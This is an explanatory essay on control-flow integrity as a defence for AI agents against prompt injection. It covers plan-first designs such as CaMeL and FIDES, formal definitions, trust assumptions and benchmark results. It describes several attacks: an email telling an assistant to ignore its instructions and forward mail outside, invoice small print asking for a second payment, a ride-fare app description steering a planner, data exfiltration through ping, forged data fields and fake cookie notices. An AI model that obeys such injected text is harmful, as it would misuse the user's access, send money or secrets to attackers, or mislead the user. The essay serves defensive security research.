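# What control-flow integrity for AI agents does not protect against

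## How an agent's actions are fixed before it reads untrusted content

An AI agent has control-flow integrity (CFI) if every action it executes lies on a path in a plan derived from trusted input, mainly the user's request. In an AI agent, a large language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or paying a bill, and ordinary software carries them out through functions called tools. CFI matters because agents also read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, and that text can change what the model does next.

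Most agents work in a loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes. The software passes the conversation to the model, and the model outputs a tool call. The software runs the call, appends the result to the conversation and passes it all back to the model, repeating this until the model outputs a final answer. If a result is an email from outside, the model generates its next action from a conversation that contains both the email's text and the user's request.

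An attacker can exploit this arrangement through prompt injection, which means placing text in content the agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, to be sent to the user's manager. One of those emails tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. An agent that complies acts with the user's access rights. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, attributes the weakness to applications joining trusted and untrusted text into a single stream of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. He named the attack after SQL injection, in which text meant as data runs as a database command. Planning in advance addresses only what *Can CaMeLs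 Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls "indirect" prompt injection, not cases where users type the harmful instruction themselves.

Neither training the model to ignore such text nor filtering the text out first guarantees protection. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work in which attackers who adapted to each defence got past twelve recent defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as security, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses. The designs below assume that some model will follow injected instructions, and they limit what that model can do.

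### Two models with ordinary software between them

The basic idea comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023), which proposed splitting an assistant's work between two language models. The planner takes the user's request and decides on the actions, and it never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content and returns values such as a summary or a date, but has no tools. A controller, which is regular software and not a language model, sits between them. When the planner requests the latest email, the controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the planner only the name. The planner can then request a summary of `$VAR1` and have it shown to the user without receiving any text the sender wrote.

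Fixing an agent's actions before it reads untrusted content stops an injected instruction from reaching the model that chooses those actions, but it does less to protect the values they use. Dongol counts an injection as successful if the agent issues a call that isn't in the plan or if the injection corrupts a value that the plan uses. Willison recounts an example of the second case in a later post. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner correctly delegates the search for the address to the quarantined model. An injection in the notes causes that model to return the attacker's address, so the agent carries out every step as planned but sends the document to the wrong person.

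CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses both cases. Its planner turns the request into a program in a restricted version of Python, which a trusted custom interpreter runs. The interpreter does the controller's job and also tracks a label for every value, recording where the value came from and who may receive it (called a capability in CaMeL). Before each tool call, it applies a policy, a rule that decides from the labels and the arguments whether the call may proceed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes this combination as separation of duty, which blocks attacker-controlled control flow, joined to information-flow control, which blocks attacker-controlled data flow.

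### The plan for an invoice

Suppose a user types, "Find Acme's latest invoice; if it is under £500, pay it; otherwise forward it to Dana," where Dana is a colleague. A CaMeL-style planner receives this request and a description of the available tools, and writes something like the following.

```
1  email   = find_latest_email(sender="Acme", about="invoice")
2  amount  = ask_quarantined("Total due, in pounds?", email, type=number)
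3  account = saved_payee("Acme")
4  if amount < 500:
5      pay(account, amount)
6  else:
7      forward(email, to=contact("Dana"))
```

At this point the invoice is still unopened. The planner never receives the amount; `amount` is a placeholder for a number that the interpreter will fill in later. Only the actions on lines 5 and 7 change anything in the world, and each run performs one of them.

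Suppose the invoice also contains small print telling AI assistants to pay a second account. In the ordinary loop, the model that chooses the actions would read that sentence. Here only the quarantined model reads it, on line 2, and the interpreter accepts only a number from that model. The quarantined model may well try to obey the small print, but it has no tool to call, and the plan has no line for a second payment. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses almost the same case, taken from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates an agent's work in banking, travel, office software and Slack. In that case, a bill tells the agent to pay the attacker a fixed sum as well. An agent whose model obeys the text pays twice, first the attacker and then the bill, while an agent that runs the plan unchanged pays at most once, because the plan has a single payment command and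 never returns to it.

### Labels and the check before payment

The labels come into play as the interpreter works down the plan. Each tool attaches a label to whatever it returns, and the interpreter computes labels for anything derived from those results. For the invoice task, a reasonable set would be:

| Value | Where it came from | Trusted? | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `email` | a message from outside the firm | no | the firm's staff and Acme |
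| `amount` | the quarantined model's reading of `email` | no | the firm's staff and Acme |
| `account` | the user's list of saved payees | yes | the firm's staff and Acme |
| `contact("Dana")` | the user's address book | yes | the firm's staff |
| `500` | the user's request | yes | anyone |

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is, which is why `amount` inherits the status of `email` even though it is only a number. For confidentiality, the system takes the intersection of the inputs' permitted readers. In Costa and colleagues' example, if A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. In information-flow control, labels form a lattice with a partial order ⊑ and a join operation ⊔. The notation ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that data may flow from label ℓ₁ to label ℓ₂, and the join of two labels is the least restrictive label that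 covers both.

Somebody at the firm must have written policies for the tools beforehand. These would do:

```
pay(account, amount):  allow if account is trusted and amount <= 1000
forward(message, to):  allow if "to" is trusted and may receive message
in all other cases:    ask the user
```

If the invoice is for £430, the interpreter takes the branch to line 5 and checks both arguments before making the call. The account came from the saved payees, so it counts as trusted. The amount is untrusted, but the policy allows untrusted amounts up to £1,000, so the payment goes through. If the invoice is for £620, the interpreter goes to line 7 instead and checks that Dana, as a member of staff, may receive the email.

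The check would matter more if the planner had written line 3 so that it used the quarantined model to read the bank details from the invoice. That plan looks equally sensible, and it may be the only one available for a new supplier. But `account` would then carry an untrusted label, so the interpreter would prompt the user before any money moved. The problem is the same as in the Bob case, with a bank account in place of an email address.

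The policy can be more or less strict. Costa and colleagues give a basic rule that allows a consequential tool call (one with effects that matter) only if the call itself and all of its arguments are trusted. This rule would block every invoice payment, since the amount always comes from Acme. For sending messages, they also describe a looser, per-argument version, in which the recipient must be trusted but the message body need not be. The payment policy above follows the looser version. It also lets an untrusted number determine, on line 4, which of the two branches runs. Control-flow integrity permits this because both branches belong to the plan. Data-flow integrity (DFI) is a stronger property that prevents untrusted data from determining which branch runs or setting security-critical arguments.

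### Planning once and planning step by step

CaMeL fixes the entire program before the first tool call. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the agent loop. Its planner chooses one action at a time without seeing the tool results that could carry an injection. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) present both as variants of the same two-model design.

FIDES would handle the invoice roughly as follows. The planner requests Acme's latest email. The software compares the label of each part of the result with the label of the conversation. If a part is less trusted than the conversation, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. A trusted field, perhaps a timestamp from the firm's own mail server, can stay visible. The planner has not written an "if" for the software to resolve, so it has to check for itself whether the total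 is under £500. It sends the variable to the quarantined model with that question and requires a yes or no answer. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing anything outside a given format, enforces this requirement. The planner then inspects the answer. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the amount, which stays hidden in another variable, and requests a payment using that variable's name. The software substitutes the actual value and its label, and checks the policy before it makes the call.

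The planner has therefore learnt one bit from untrusted content. Costa and colleagues handle this by adding a value's type to its label and ordering types by how much information they can hold. A Boolean holds less than a choice from a short list, which holds less than free text. A policy can then allow a consequential action that depends on an untrusted yes or no, and block one that depends on an untrusted paragraph. They reason that a lone Boolean is unlikely to carry an injection, which seems right as far as instructions go. They left constrained decoding out of their benchmark runs because most of the tasks did not need it.

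CaMeL plans once, writing a complete program before any untrusted text arrives. Foerster and colleagues point out that a person or another program can then read and approve it. But the planner has to foresee everything, including the format of each tool's output, because it writes code to process results that it will never receive. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full descriptions of return formats to the tools in their benchmarks before agents of this type did reasonably well. Planning also gets harder as the environment gets messier. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL plans for AgentDojo averaged about 52 lines and 5 tool calls. Their own plans for agents that operate a computer through its screen averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, with nearly 40 branches, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

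FIDES requires less advance planning, since its planner chooses one step at a time and can read whatever the labels allow. In the same computer-use experiments, however, the FIDES-style agent used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, because the software sends the planner the full history again at every step. The CaMeL-style agent used 1.88 times as many.

Some tasks fit neither system well. Costa and colleagues give the example "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app." The actions are written in the data, so the planner cannot choose them without reading it. FIDES can partly handle such tasks by having the quarantined model pick from a fixed list of permitted actions. Where that is not enough, someone has to decide whether to treat the to-do list as trusted.

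### Where the term comes from

Control-flow integrity (CFI) originally concerned compiled programs. *Control-Flow Integrity*, by Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005), proposed it against attacks that subvert the execution of machine code, for instance by overflowing a buffer in memory to change where the program jumps next. Their companion paper, *A Theory of Secure Control-Flow* (2005), defines it as the condition that execution follows only the paths allowed by a static policy. The policy is usually a control-flow graph, in which each node is a block of instructions that runs straight through and each edge is a permitted jump from one block to another. Many jumps are fixed in the code, but the program computes the destinations of others, called indirect jumps, as it runs. A CFI mechanism checks those destinations against the graph before the jump happens.

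Peters-Gill and colleagues apply the definition directly to agents, with the plan in place of the graph and the sequence and selection of tool calls in place of the jumps. Two of the older conditions also apply. *Lockdown* (2014), a CFI system for compiled programs, relies on code integrity, meaning that the attacker cannot alter the program itself. An agent likewise needs a plan that nobody can edit once the interpreter has started on it. *Lockdown* also notes that CFI can be no more precise than the graph it enforces, and the same is true of a plan. A plan to "pay whichever invoices the quarantined model selects" permits far more than the seven lines above, even if the interpreter enforces it faithfully.

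The analogy with classical CFI weakens because agents and compiled programs get their control-flow graphs differently. Developers can derive a compiled program's graph once, from code that already exists. *A survey of Hardware-based Control Flow Integrity (CFI)* (2017) notes that a static graph therefore cannot serve for code that a program generates while running. An agent's plan is that kind of code, because a language model writes a new one for every request. The scheme works only because the model writes the plan before any untrusted content arrives. The plan also can't be checked against a source program, only against a sentence in English. Arguments matter more for agents, too. A single machine instruction is mostly harmless by itself, but one call to `pay` with the wrong account number can do all the damage without departing from the permitted path. Systems for agents therefore put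 much of their effort into labels and policies, which classical CFI does not have.

### What has to be trusted

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of all components that must work correctly for a system's guarantee to hold. For the invoice agent, it includes the planner, the tool descriptions it reads, the interpreter, the policies, the code that attaches labels to tool results, and the underlying operating system and hardware. Dongol covers part of this TCB with "trusted execution", one of seven assumptions about deployment, under which a trusted interpreter runs the plan so that the model cannot skip or alter its steps. The quarantined model is outside the TCB for control flow, since the design assumes that it will return false values.

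CaMeL's interpreter is a Python program that enforces its rules in user space. This means that an ordinary application process does the checking and relies on the operating system and hardware to keep other programs out of its memory. The operating system doesn't track CaMeL's labels or check its policies, so it treats a payment that the policy approved and one that was never checked against the policy the same way, as network traffic from a process with permission to use the network.

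A side channel is an observable effect, such as timing or the number of requests, that reveals information outside the outputs a policy checks. The policy on `forward` checks who will receive the email, but not how long the agent took to reach that step or which servers it contacted on the way. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets from their formal model of FIDES, and Dongol also leaves side channels out of scope.

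## What the guarantee states, what it assumes and what its tests count

Control-flow integrity has a short formal statement. Let t be the initial task, meaning everything the planner receives as trusted input before it writes the plan, and let P be the plan. Let u be the untrusted content that the agent meets during a run, such as the text of an email. Trace(P, u) is the sequence of actions the interpreter carries out when it runs P on u, and Paths(P) is the set of all sequences that P permits. CFI holds if

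```
P = Plan(t),  and for every u:  Trace(P, u) ∈ Paths(P)
```

The first part matters as much as the second. Because P depends only on t, an attacker who controls u cannot add anything to Paths(P). If the planner could read u, the attacker could help write the plan, and the interpreter would still follow it.

Leaving aside the values of the arguments, the invoice plan has two complete paths:

```
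find_latest_email → ask_quarantined → saved_payee → pay
find_latest_email → ask_quarantined → saved_payee → contact → forward
```

It also permits shorter sequences, where the run stops early because a policy blocks a call or a tool fails. The CFI condition covers every u, including text nobody has thought of yet, so it is not a claim about how often attacks fail. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes its system's plan as a hard constraint on the execution traces that can follow.

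### Noninterference, which asks for more

Noninterference is the property that changing a protected input changes nothing a given observer can see. The idea goes back to Goguen and Meseguer in 1982, whose work Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, cite among the foundations of their own system. It has one form for integrity and one for confidentiality:

```
Integrity:        for all u, u′:  Trace(P, u) = Trace(P, u′)
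Confidentiality:  for all s, s′:  Obs(P, s) = Obs(P, s′)
```

Here s is a secret, and Obs(P, s) is everything a given observer can see of the run. Both forms compare two runs, whereas CFI concerns one run at a time.

The invoice plan satisfies CFI but neither form of noninterference. An invoice for £430 leads to a payment, and an invoice for £620 leads to a forwarded email. Both traces are in Paths(P), but they differ, so integrity noninterference fails. Acme can choose which action the agent takes by choosing the invoice total. Confidentiality noninterference fails if the total is secret and an outsider can see which servers the agent contacts, though not what it sends them. The agent contacts the bank for the first invoice and only the mail server for the second, so the outsider learns whether the total is under £500. This is an implicit flow, meaning that information passes through which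 branch or loop runs, without the program copying the secret value.

Integrity noninterference does not imply CFI either. A faulty interpreter that added the same second payment to every run, whatever the invoice contained, could satisfy noninterference while breaking CFI.

Strict integrity noninterference would also rule out the task itself, since the user wants the agent's behaviour to depend on the total. Choudhary and colleagues define something in between for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before the agent reads any untrusted part of the screen, the system fixes two functions. One, f_end, extracts permitted values from the untrusted part, and the other, f_act, turns those values into an action. Their condition, generation integrity, is

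```
Generate(U, H, (oᵀ, oᵁ)) = f_act(oᵀ, f_end(oᵁ))   for every admissible oᵁ
```

where U is the user's instruction, H is the history, and oᵀ and oᵁ are the trusted and untrusted parts of the screen. For the invoice, f_end would return the total, and f_act would pay below £500 and forward otherwise. Two invoices from which f_end returns the same total must then produce the same action, whatever else they contain. The sender still controls the total.

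Data-flow integrity is closer to noninterference because it stops untrusted data from choosing the branch. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a system that enforces data-flow integrity less strictly than the definition suggests. COBRA lets an untrusted value select a branch if the value satisfies constraints that the plan fixed in advance.

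All of these properties also depend on what counts as an action. Choudhary and colleagues attacked a CaMeL-style computer-use agent whose task was to upvote a particular post. The agent's plan was to have a vision model locate the upvote button, then click the coordinates the model returned. In 4 of 5 runs, content planted on the page led the model to return the coordinates of another post's downvote button. The program took the same branch and made the same call as it would have without the planted content, so there was no violation under a definition of CFI that counts only "click" as the action. A tool called `upvote(post)` would be less vulnerable to this attack because its name and argument specify the vote and the post.

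### Four premises

CFI by itself does not make the invoice agent safe to use. Its users rely on four premises as well:

1. The initial task is authentic and benign.
2. The planner writes a plan that is faithful to it.
3. The interpreter runs the plan correctly, and nothing can bypass it.
4. The attacker observes only what the policy accounts for.

A harmful task breaks the first of these. If a user asks the agent to defraud somebody, the interpreter enforces the fraudulent plan. A forged task breaks it in another way, because attacker text that reaches the planner, perhaps inside a tool description or a passage the user pasted, makes P depend on the attacker. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) consider how these first trust labels are assigned to be under-specified in every system they surveyed. The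 usual simplification is to trust whatever the user types, which fails when someone persuades the user to paste in a stranger's text.

The premise about the planner fails when the plan does something the user did not ask for or permits much more than the task needs. The formal condition cannot detect this because it compares the run with P, not P with the user's intentions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, similarly argues that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures the constraints the user intended. It treats checking this as an open research problem.

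The third premise fails if the interpreter has bugs or if requests can bypass it. The position paper uses the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every request from an untrusted component pass through the checker. COBRA checks web requests and tool calls, so neither check covers a mail program that sends by SMTP, the standard mail protocol, or a desktop program that writes straight to disk. The tools must also behave as described, or a correct call can have an unexpected effect.

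Side channels and implicit flows break the premise about what the attacker observes. The CFI condition has no term for an observer, so it can hold while a secret leaks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for the network utility `ping`. An injected instruction used `ping` to send secrets out in the name lookup that precedes a ping. Claude Code did not fix a plan in advance, but a fixed plan would not have prevented the leak if it included `ping` and the policy did not cover the lookup.

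Branch steering, which means supplying false data so that an approved plan takes the branch the attacker prefers, breaks none of the four premises. Suppose Acme bills £499 for work worth £300. The user's request is genuine, the plan matches it, the interpreter works and nobody is watching the network. The agent still pays £199 too much, and the trace is in Paths(P). The same is true of a false value in an argument that the policy permits. A tighter policy can limit the loss, but making the premises more secure cannot, because the guarantee does not exclude this harm.

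### What published systems trust

Systems with similar designs can assume quite different attackers. ACE, by Li and colleagues, runs third-party apps on behalf of a language model. It writes an abstract plan from the user's query alone and only then matches the steps to installed apps. Secure-CUA, by Choudhary and colleagues, writes a small program for each action on the screen. Baya, described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), turns a request into a Python program before it visits the live website. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a runtime that differs from the other three systems because it controls what an agent may affect without fixing its plan.

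| System | What it trusts | What the attacker controls | What it excludes or does not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, by Li and colleagues | the user's query; the user's labels on data sources; the process that manages permissions | one or more installed apps and their outputs; in the strong threat model, also their descriptions and input formats | escape from the containers that isolate apps; side channels; leaks that follow from missing labels |
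| Secure-CUA, by Choudhary and colleagues | the user's instruction; the application's own interface; the agent's code and model parameters; the runtime, browser and operating system | text, images, layout and controls in the untrusted parts of the screen | compromise of any trusted component; attacker content that the system has labelled as trusted |
| Agent libOS, by Zhang | the runtime; the Python interpreter; storage; the operating system; the human who approves requests | the model's output, files, retrieved documents, tool results, generated code | stopping untrusted text from changing the plan; forwarding by a trusted recipient; kernel-grade sandboxing |
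| Baya, by Chow and colleagues | the user; website operators; model providers; the site's backend and interface code | comments, reviews, forum posts, advertisements and third-party listings | manipulated outcomes; false information; denial of service; compromised trusted components |

Assumptions about the language model itself differ widely. Choudhary and colleagues put its parameters inside the trusted computing base, but note that this doesn't mean the model will decide correctly when it reads untrusted content. Zhang makes the harsher assumption that any model output may be hostile, but Agent libOS also offers a different guarantee. An injection could still persuade an agent running on it to attempt a second payment, and the runtime would refuse only if the agent lacked the authority to make it. Zhang does not claim control-flow integrity, so Agent libOS can't replace a fixed plan, though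 it could be used underneath one.

Threat models also differ in whether they treat app descriptions as trustworthy. ACE's weak model does, while its strong model allows an attacker to write them. Li and colleagues show the risk with a ride-fare app whose description contained an instruction for the planner of an earlier system, IsolateGPT, to leave out a competing app. The planner followed it, and the user saw only one fare. ACE's abstract planner never receives the descriptions, and a separate step compares each app with the plan independently of the others. Baya's planner relies on documentation of the website's operations, and Baya's creators trust both that documentation and the website's operator. Their threat model excludes an attacker inside the company that runs the site, while ACE's is mainly about malicious app developers.

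Three of the four assume the user's request is trustworthy. Zhang trusts the human's approvals but lists free-text answers from the same human among the things an attacker may control. Labelling is a shared weakness. ACE needs the user to label every source of information, and Secure-CUA used hand-written rules to mark the untrusted parts of each web page. Choudhary and colleagues assume that those rules catch everything an attacker can write.

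### What a zero attack rate measures

Researchers usually test these systems by running a set of attacks and reporting the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that achieve their goal. This rate depends on which attacks are in the set, what counts as success and how many attempts the attacker gets. Narisetty and colleagues cite red-team tests of Claude Opus 4.5, without any system of this kind around it, in which attacks in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

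ACE prevented all 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark in which one app returns a malicious response intended to trigger another app. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent invoked any of the attacker's apps. Those apps were never in the plan, and no model reads an app's raw output in a way that could add them, so the perfect score is mostly evidence that the implementation does what the design requires. Passing a false value to an app in the plan would not have counted as a successful attack. ACE completed 75.2% of the user tasks in its best configuration, and the runs that failed still counted as secure.

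COBRA shows how much test results depend on the choice of attacks. Zingrillo and colleagues assembled 1,312 attacks from four published benchmarks and report a 0% success rate on the 1,259 that fall within COBRA's threat model. They do not list the 53 attacks outside it, but their counts for each benchmark account for all of them. Two of the benchmarks concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

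| Benchmark | Attacks | Within the threat model | Outside it | Why the rest are outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 51 | 21 | 30 | they use channels, such as SMTP, that the web proxy does not inspect |
| WASP | 21 | 19 | 2 | the request is authorised, and the harm lies in the meaning of its free text |
| MCPTox | 1,223 | 1,210 | 13 | the tool call is identical to a legitimate one, but the server does something hidden |
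| MCPSecBench | 17 | 9 | 8 | they target the host's commands, the transport, or bugs in client and server software |

COBRA blocked the 30 excluded OS-Harm cases anyway, as did a plain two-model system without COBRA's extra checks, because the plan did not contain the injected actions. The paper claims no protection against the remaining 23 excluded attacks. They are under 2% of the total, but this proportion depends on the make-up of the benchmarks and is a poor guide to how common such attacks would be in use. MCPTox alone supplies 96% of the attacks in the headline figure. It has 1,210 cases in which a poisoned tool changes a visible call and 13 in which a dishonest server does its damage out of sight. An attacker who knew about COBRA would presumably choose the second kind.

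COBRA stopped every in-scope attack in WASP only when it had an approved description of each website's operations. Without one, it could only restrict which sites the agent contacted, and 14 of the 19 in-scope attacks succeeded. On GitLab, a code-hosting site, posting a comment and adding a new access key are both requests to the same host, so a rule about hosts cannot allow one and block the other. Baya also had a 0% attack success rate on WASP, against 25.5% for an agent that ran the ordinary loop in a browser, but it relied on a documented interface that its developers had built by hand for each site.

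Benchmark authors wrote the 1,259 attacks in advance, and many are variations on one another, while a real attacker looks for the case they left out. The attacks are therefore not independent random draws from everything attackers might do. If they were, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.24% with 95% confidence.

Choudhary and colleagues ran Secure-CUA only on benign tasks and argue for its security with a theorem instead. If every step satisfies generation integrity, each command acts on the intended part of the screen, and the runtime mediates everything, then untrusted content can influence any finite run only in the permitted ways. The proof goes by induction over the steps and covers attackers who adapt as the run proceeds. The security argument therefore doesn't depend on a representative set of attacks, but it depends entirely on the theorem's assumptions,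 including the hand-written labels.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Published attacks are also a weak test because they were not designed for the defence being tested. Most of the twelve defences that adaptive attackers broke had reported attack success rates near zero on fixed benchmarks. Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that most of the headline figures for the newer "out-of-band" defences, which enforce a policy outside the model, also came from fixed benchmarks. They then tested one of these defences against adaptive attacks.

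The evaluators tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about tools and arguments. A language model writes those rules for the task and can update them after seeing tool results. In this study, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both ran the agent and wrote the rules. The evaluators used AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace suites, taking the first eight user tasks and all the injection tasks from each. They tested an undefended agent against AgentDojo's standard attack, and an agent protected by Progent against both that attack and one of their own. Their attack presented the malicious action as a routine step that was already authorised, to try to get the model to widen the rules to allow it. They ran the whole study three times.

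| Suite | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite disguise made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions, which would mean the low figure reflects a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The workspace suite provides no evidence about Progent, because the small model ignored injections there even when undefended. Without that suite, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%. In banking, the adaptive attack did better than the standard one by 1.8 percentage points. The paper describes this change as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than either of the standard deviations reported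 (0.7 and 1.3). With three runs and so few tasks, a difference in either direction is weak evidence.

Under attack, the defense lowered the agent's task completion from 45.2% to 27.1%, and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The evaluators acknowledge that they used a weak model and a single attack template, that they tested no attack that used the model's internals, and that the study has not been peer reviewed. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own security tools on this kind of enforcement.

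A larger test, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced a similar result for Progent. It used a language model to rewrite injections repeatedly, with no feedback except whether each attempt had worked, against ten defences and five agent models. The PIGuard filter, which had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. Of the five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent did as well against the rewritten ones.

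These results make it more plausible that a rule outside the model is harder to defeat than a filter. They are weaker evidence for control-flow integrity as defined above, because Progent does not commit to a plan before reading untrusted content, and the component that updates its rules reads tool results. Narisetty and colleagues leave CaMeL to future work. They also leave open whether an attack could succeed using only actions the agent already has permission to take, and this kind of attack matters most for an agent with a fixed plan.

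### Which of the uncovered threats AgentDojo exercises

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the published figures, has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case pairs a benign request with hostile text in something the agent reads, and an attack counts as successful if the agent carries out the injected goal in a simulated environment. This is a reasonable test of whether injections can add actions to a run, but it tests very little of what the guarantee leaves out.

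AgentDojo's simulated users are benign, so its tests do not include harmful requests. The attack text does not reach the planner through its trusted input, and the attacks do not target the interpreter's own code. A plan that misreads the request usually counts as a failed task, not a successful attack. Scoring depends on what the tool calls did, so a secret leaked through timing or network traffic would not change the score. AutoDojo keeps AgentDojo's environments but changes the attacks, and it has similar limits. Ma and colleagues state that they trust the user, the runtime and any installed defence.

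The tests only partly cover harm within the plan. The attacker's goals in AutoDojo include calling a legitimate tool with arguments the attacker chooses, a failure that CFI permits and labels are meant to catch. But its injections are still instructions. A plausible false price can send a plan down the wrong branch without containing any instruction, and Zingrillo and colleagues built a separate benchmark, STEER-Bench, to measure this. The tests also omit misleading text. If a poisoned document leads the agent to give its user a false summary, no tool call has gone wrong. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly chose not to address this.

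The results also depend on which user tasks are tested. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever some content required, as in the to-do list example. A fixed plan cannot handle such tasks. Chow and colleagues cite an analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, that found no tasks of this kind. According to the analysis, a program without a language model could do 81% of the benchmark's tasks, and the other 19% needed a model only to interpret text. Baya's 77.8% completion rate comes from an audited revision of WebArena, so it is little evidence of how often real users would ask for something that a fixed plan cannot do.

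## Attacks that stay inside the approved plan

Suppose Acme does a job worth £998, which Dana should review, but bills it as two £499 invoices sent a week apart. When the user makes the usual request, the interpreter compares 499 with 500 and takes the payment branch. It does the same the following week, so Dana sees neither invoice. Control-flow integrity (CFI) and all four premises hold on both runs.

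Here a false total determined which branch the agent took. A false value can also fill an argument without changing the branch. If Acme bills £499 for a £300 job, for example, the agent takes the same payment branch it would have taken for an honest bill. If the agent's task is to write a summary, a falsehood can do damage just because a person believes it. In each case the sender can either lie outright or get the quarantined model to misread a true document. A better model would misread less often, but it would still pass on a lie it had read correctly.

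Chow and colleagues call both false branches and false arguments "outcome manipulation". They compare it to attacks on ordinary software that corrupt only a program's data, and they compare hijacked control flow to running arbitrary code. In their example, a seller's text gets a shopping agent to buy a counterfeit instead of the product the user wanted. Peters-Gill and colleagues make the same distinction for teams of agents. A tool's result may decide which of two queries a parent agent sends to a child agent, and they count this as branch steering because trusted input had already fixed both queries. Through that result, the attacker may be choosing between two whole sub-plans.

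### False values in arguments

Policies work best against false arguments when the task offers a trusted alternative, as the saved payees do for Acme's account number. The total has no trusted alternative, so only the £1,000 ceiling limits what a false total can cost. Some systems check arguments less consistently. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that persist from one request to the next, notes that f-secure, an earlier plan-first system, does not check the integrity of every tool call's arguments. A step already in its plan can therefore run on untrusted data.

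A single email can also contain both trusted and untrusted data, since the mail service supplies the sender's address and the sender writes the body. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) put text imitating the structure of the surrounding record into untrusted fields. Models then treated part of a message body as a separate email from someone the user knew. The agent still does the user's task, but with the attacker's data. Depending on the model, the attack succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on records in JSON, a common data format, and 33.3% to 100% of the time on web-page data. Against agents with published defences, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while forged data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

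The quarantined model in a fixed-plan agent could make the same mistake if the plan asks it who sent a message. Choi and colleagues point out that the tools treat the forged text as plain text, so a plan that reads the sender field with ordinary code should avoid the error. The quarantined model's output also keeps its untrusted label, and a policy can act on that label before a tool call. But the policies in the invoice example run only before tool calls, so nothing checks the label when the interpreter reaches an `if`.

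### Why plans for computer use branch so much

Branch steering needs a branch whose condition depends on untrusted data, and plans for agents that operate a computer through its screen have many such branches. Foerster and colleagues counted 39.7 branches in the average plan for such an agent, compared with 3.7 in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. AgentDojo's tools return structured objects, so the planner can usually list the possible cases in advance. In those plans, 79.4% of branch conditions depend only on values internal to the plan, such as loop counters. The planner for a screen-operating agent has to write the plan without seeing the screen, so it adds a fallback for each possibility, such as a closed browser, a notice covering the page or a failed click.

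In the planning method NOVA, the quarantined model describes the screen, and a second call checks the description against a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter uses the result to choose the next branch. Each NOVA plan has about 24 branches that depend on a model's output, compared with about two per plan on AgentDojo.

Removing these branches would make the agent much less useful. On 60 tasks that the undefended agent had shown it could do, plans written without NOVA's guidance averaged 11.3 branches and completed 11 of the tasks within three attempts. With the guidance, the agent completed 35.

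Foerster and colleagues left labels and policies out of their test system. A policy on `pay(account, amount)` can refer to the account, but `click(x, y)` might open a menu or confirm a transfer, and the coordinates don't show which. Their results therefore cover only planning and quarantine, which they present as a worst case for this kind of design.

### A fake cookie notice and an altered banner

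Both attacks assume an attacker who can buy an advertisement or control part of a web page but can't reach the planner. They also assume the attacker knows the task and the tools and can roughly predict the plan. This is generous to the attacker, though plans for web tasks do repeat the same early steps, such as dismissing a cookie notice.

In the first attack, an advertising banner contains a fake cookie notice. The plan includes a step in which the quarantined model finds the cookie notice. The model finds the fake one, and the click takes the agent to the attacker's site. Each search runs on whatever is on the screen at that moment, with no record of which page the step was written for. The researchers could therefore chain the trick through several sites or delay it until a later page.

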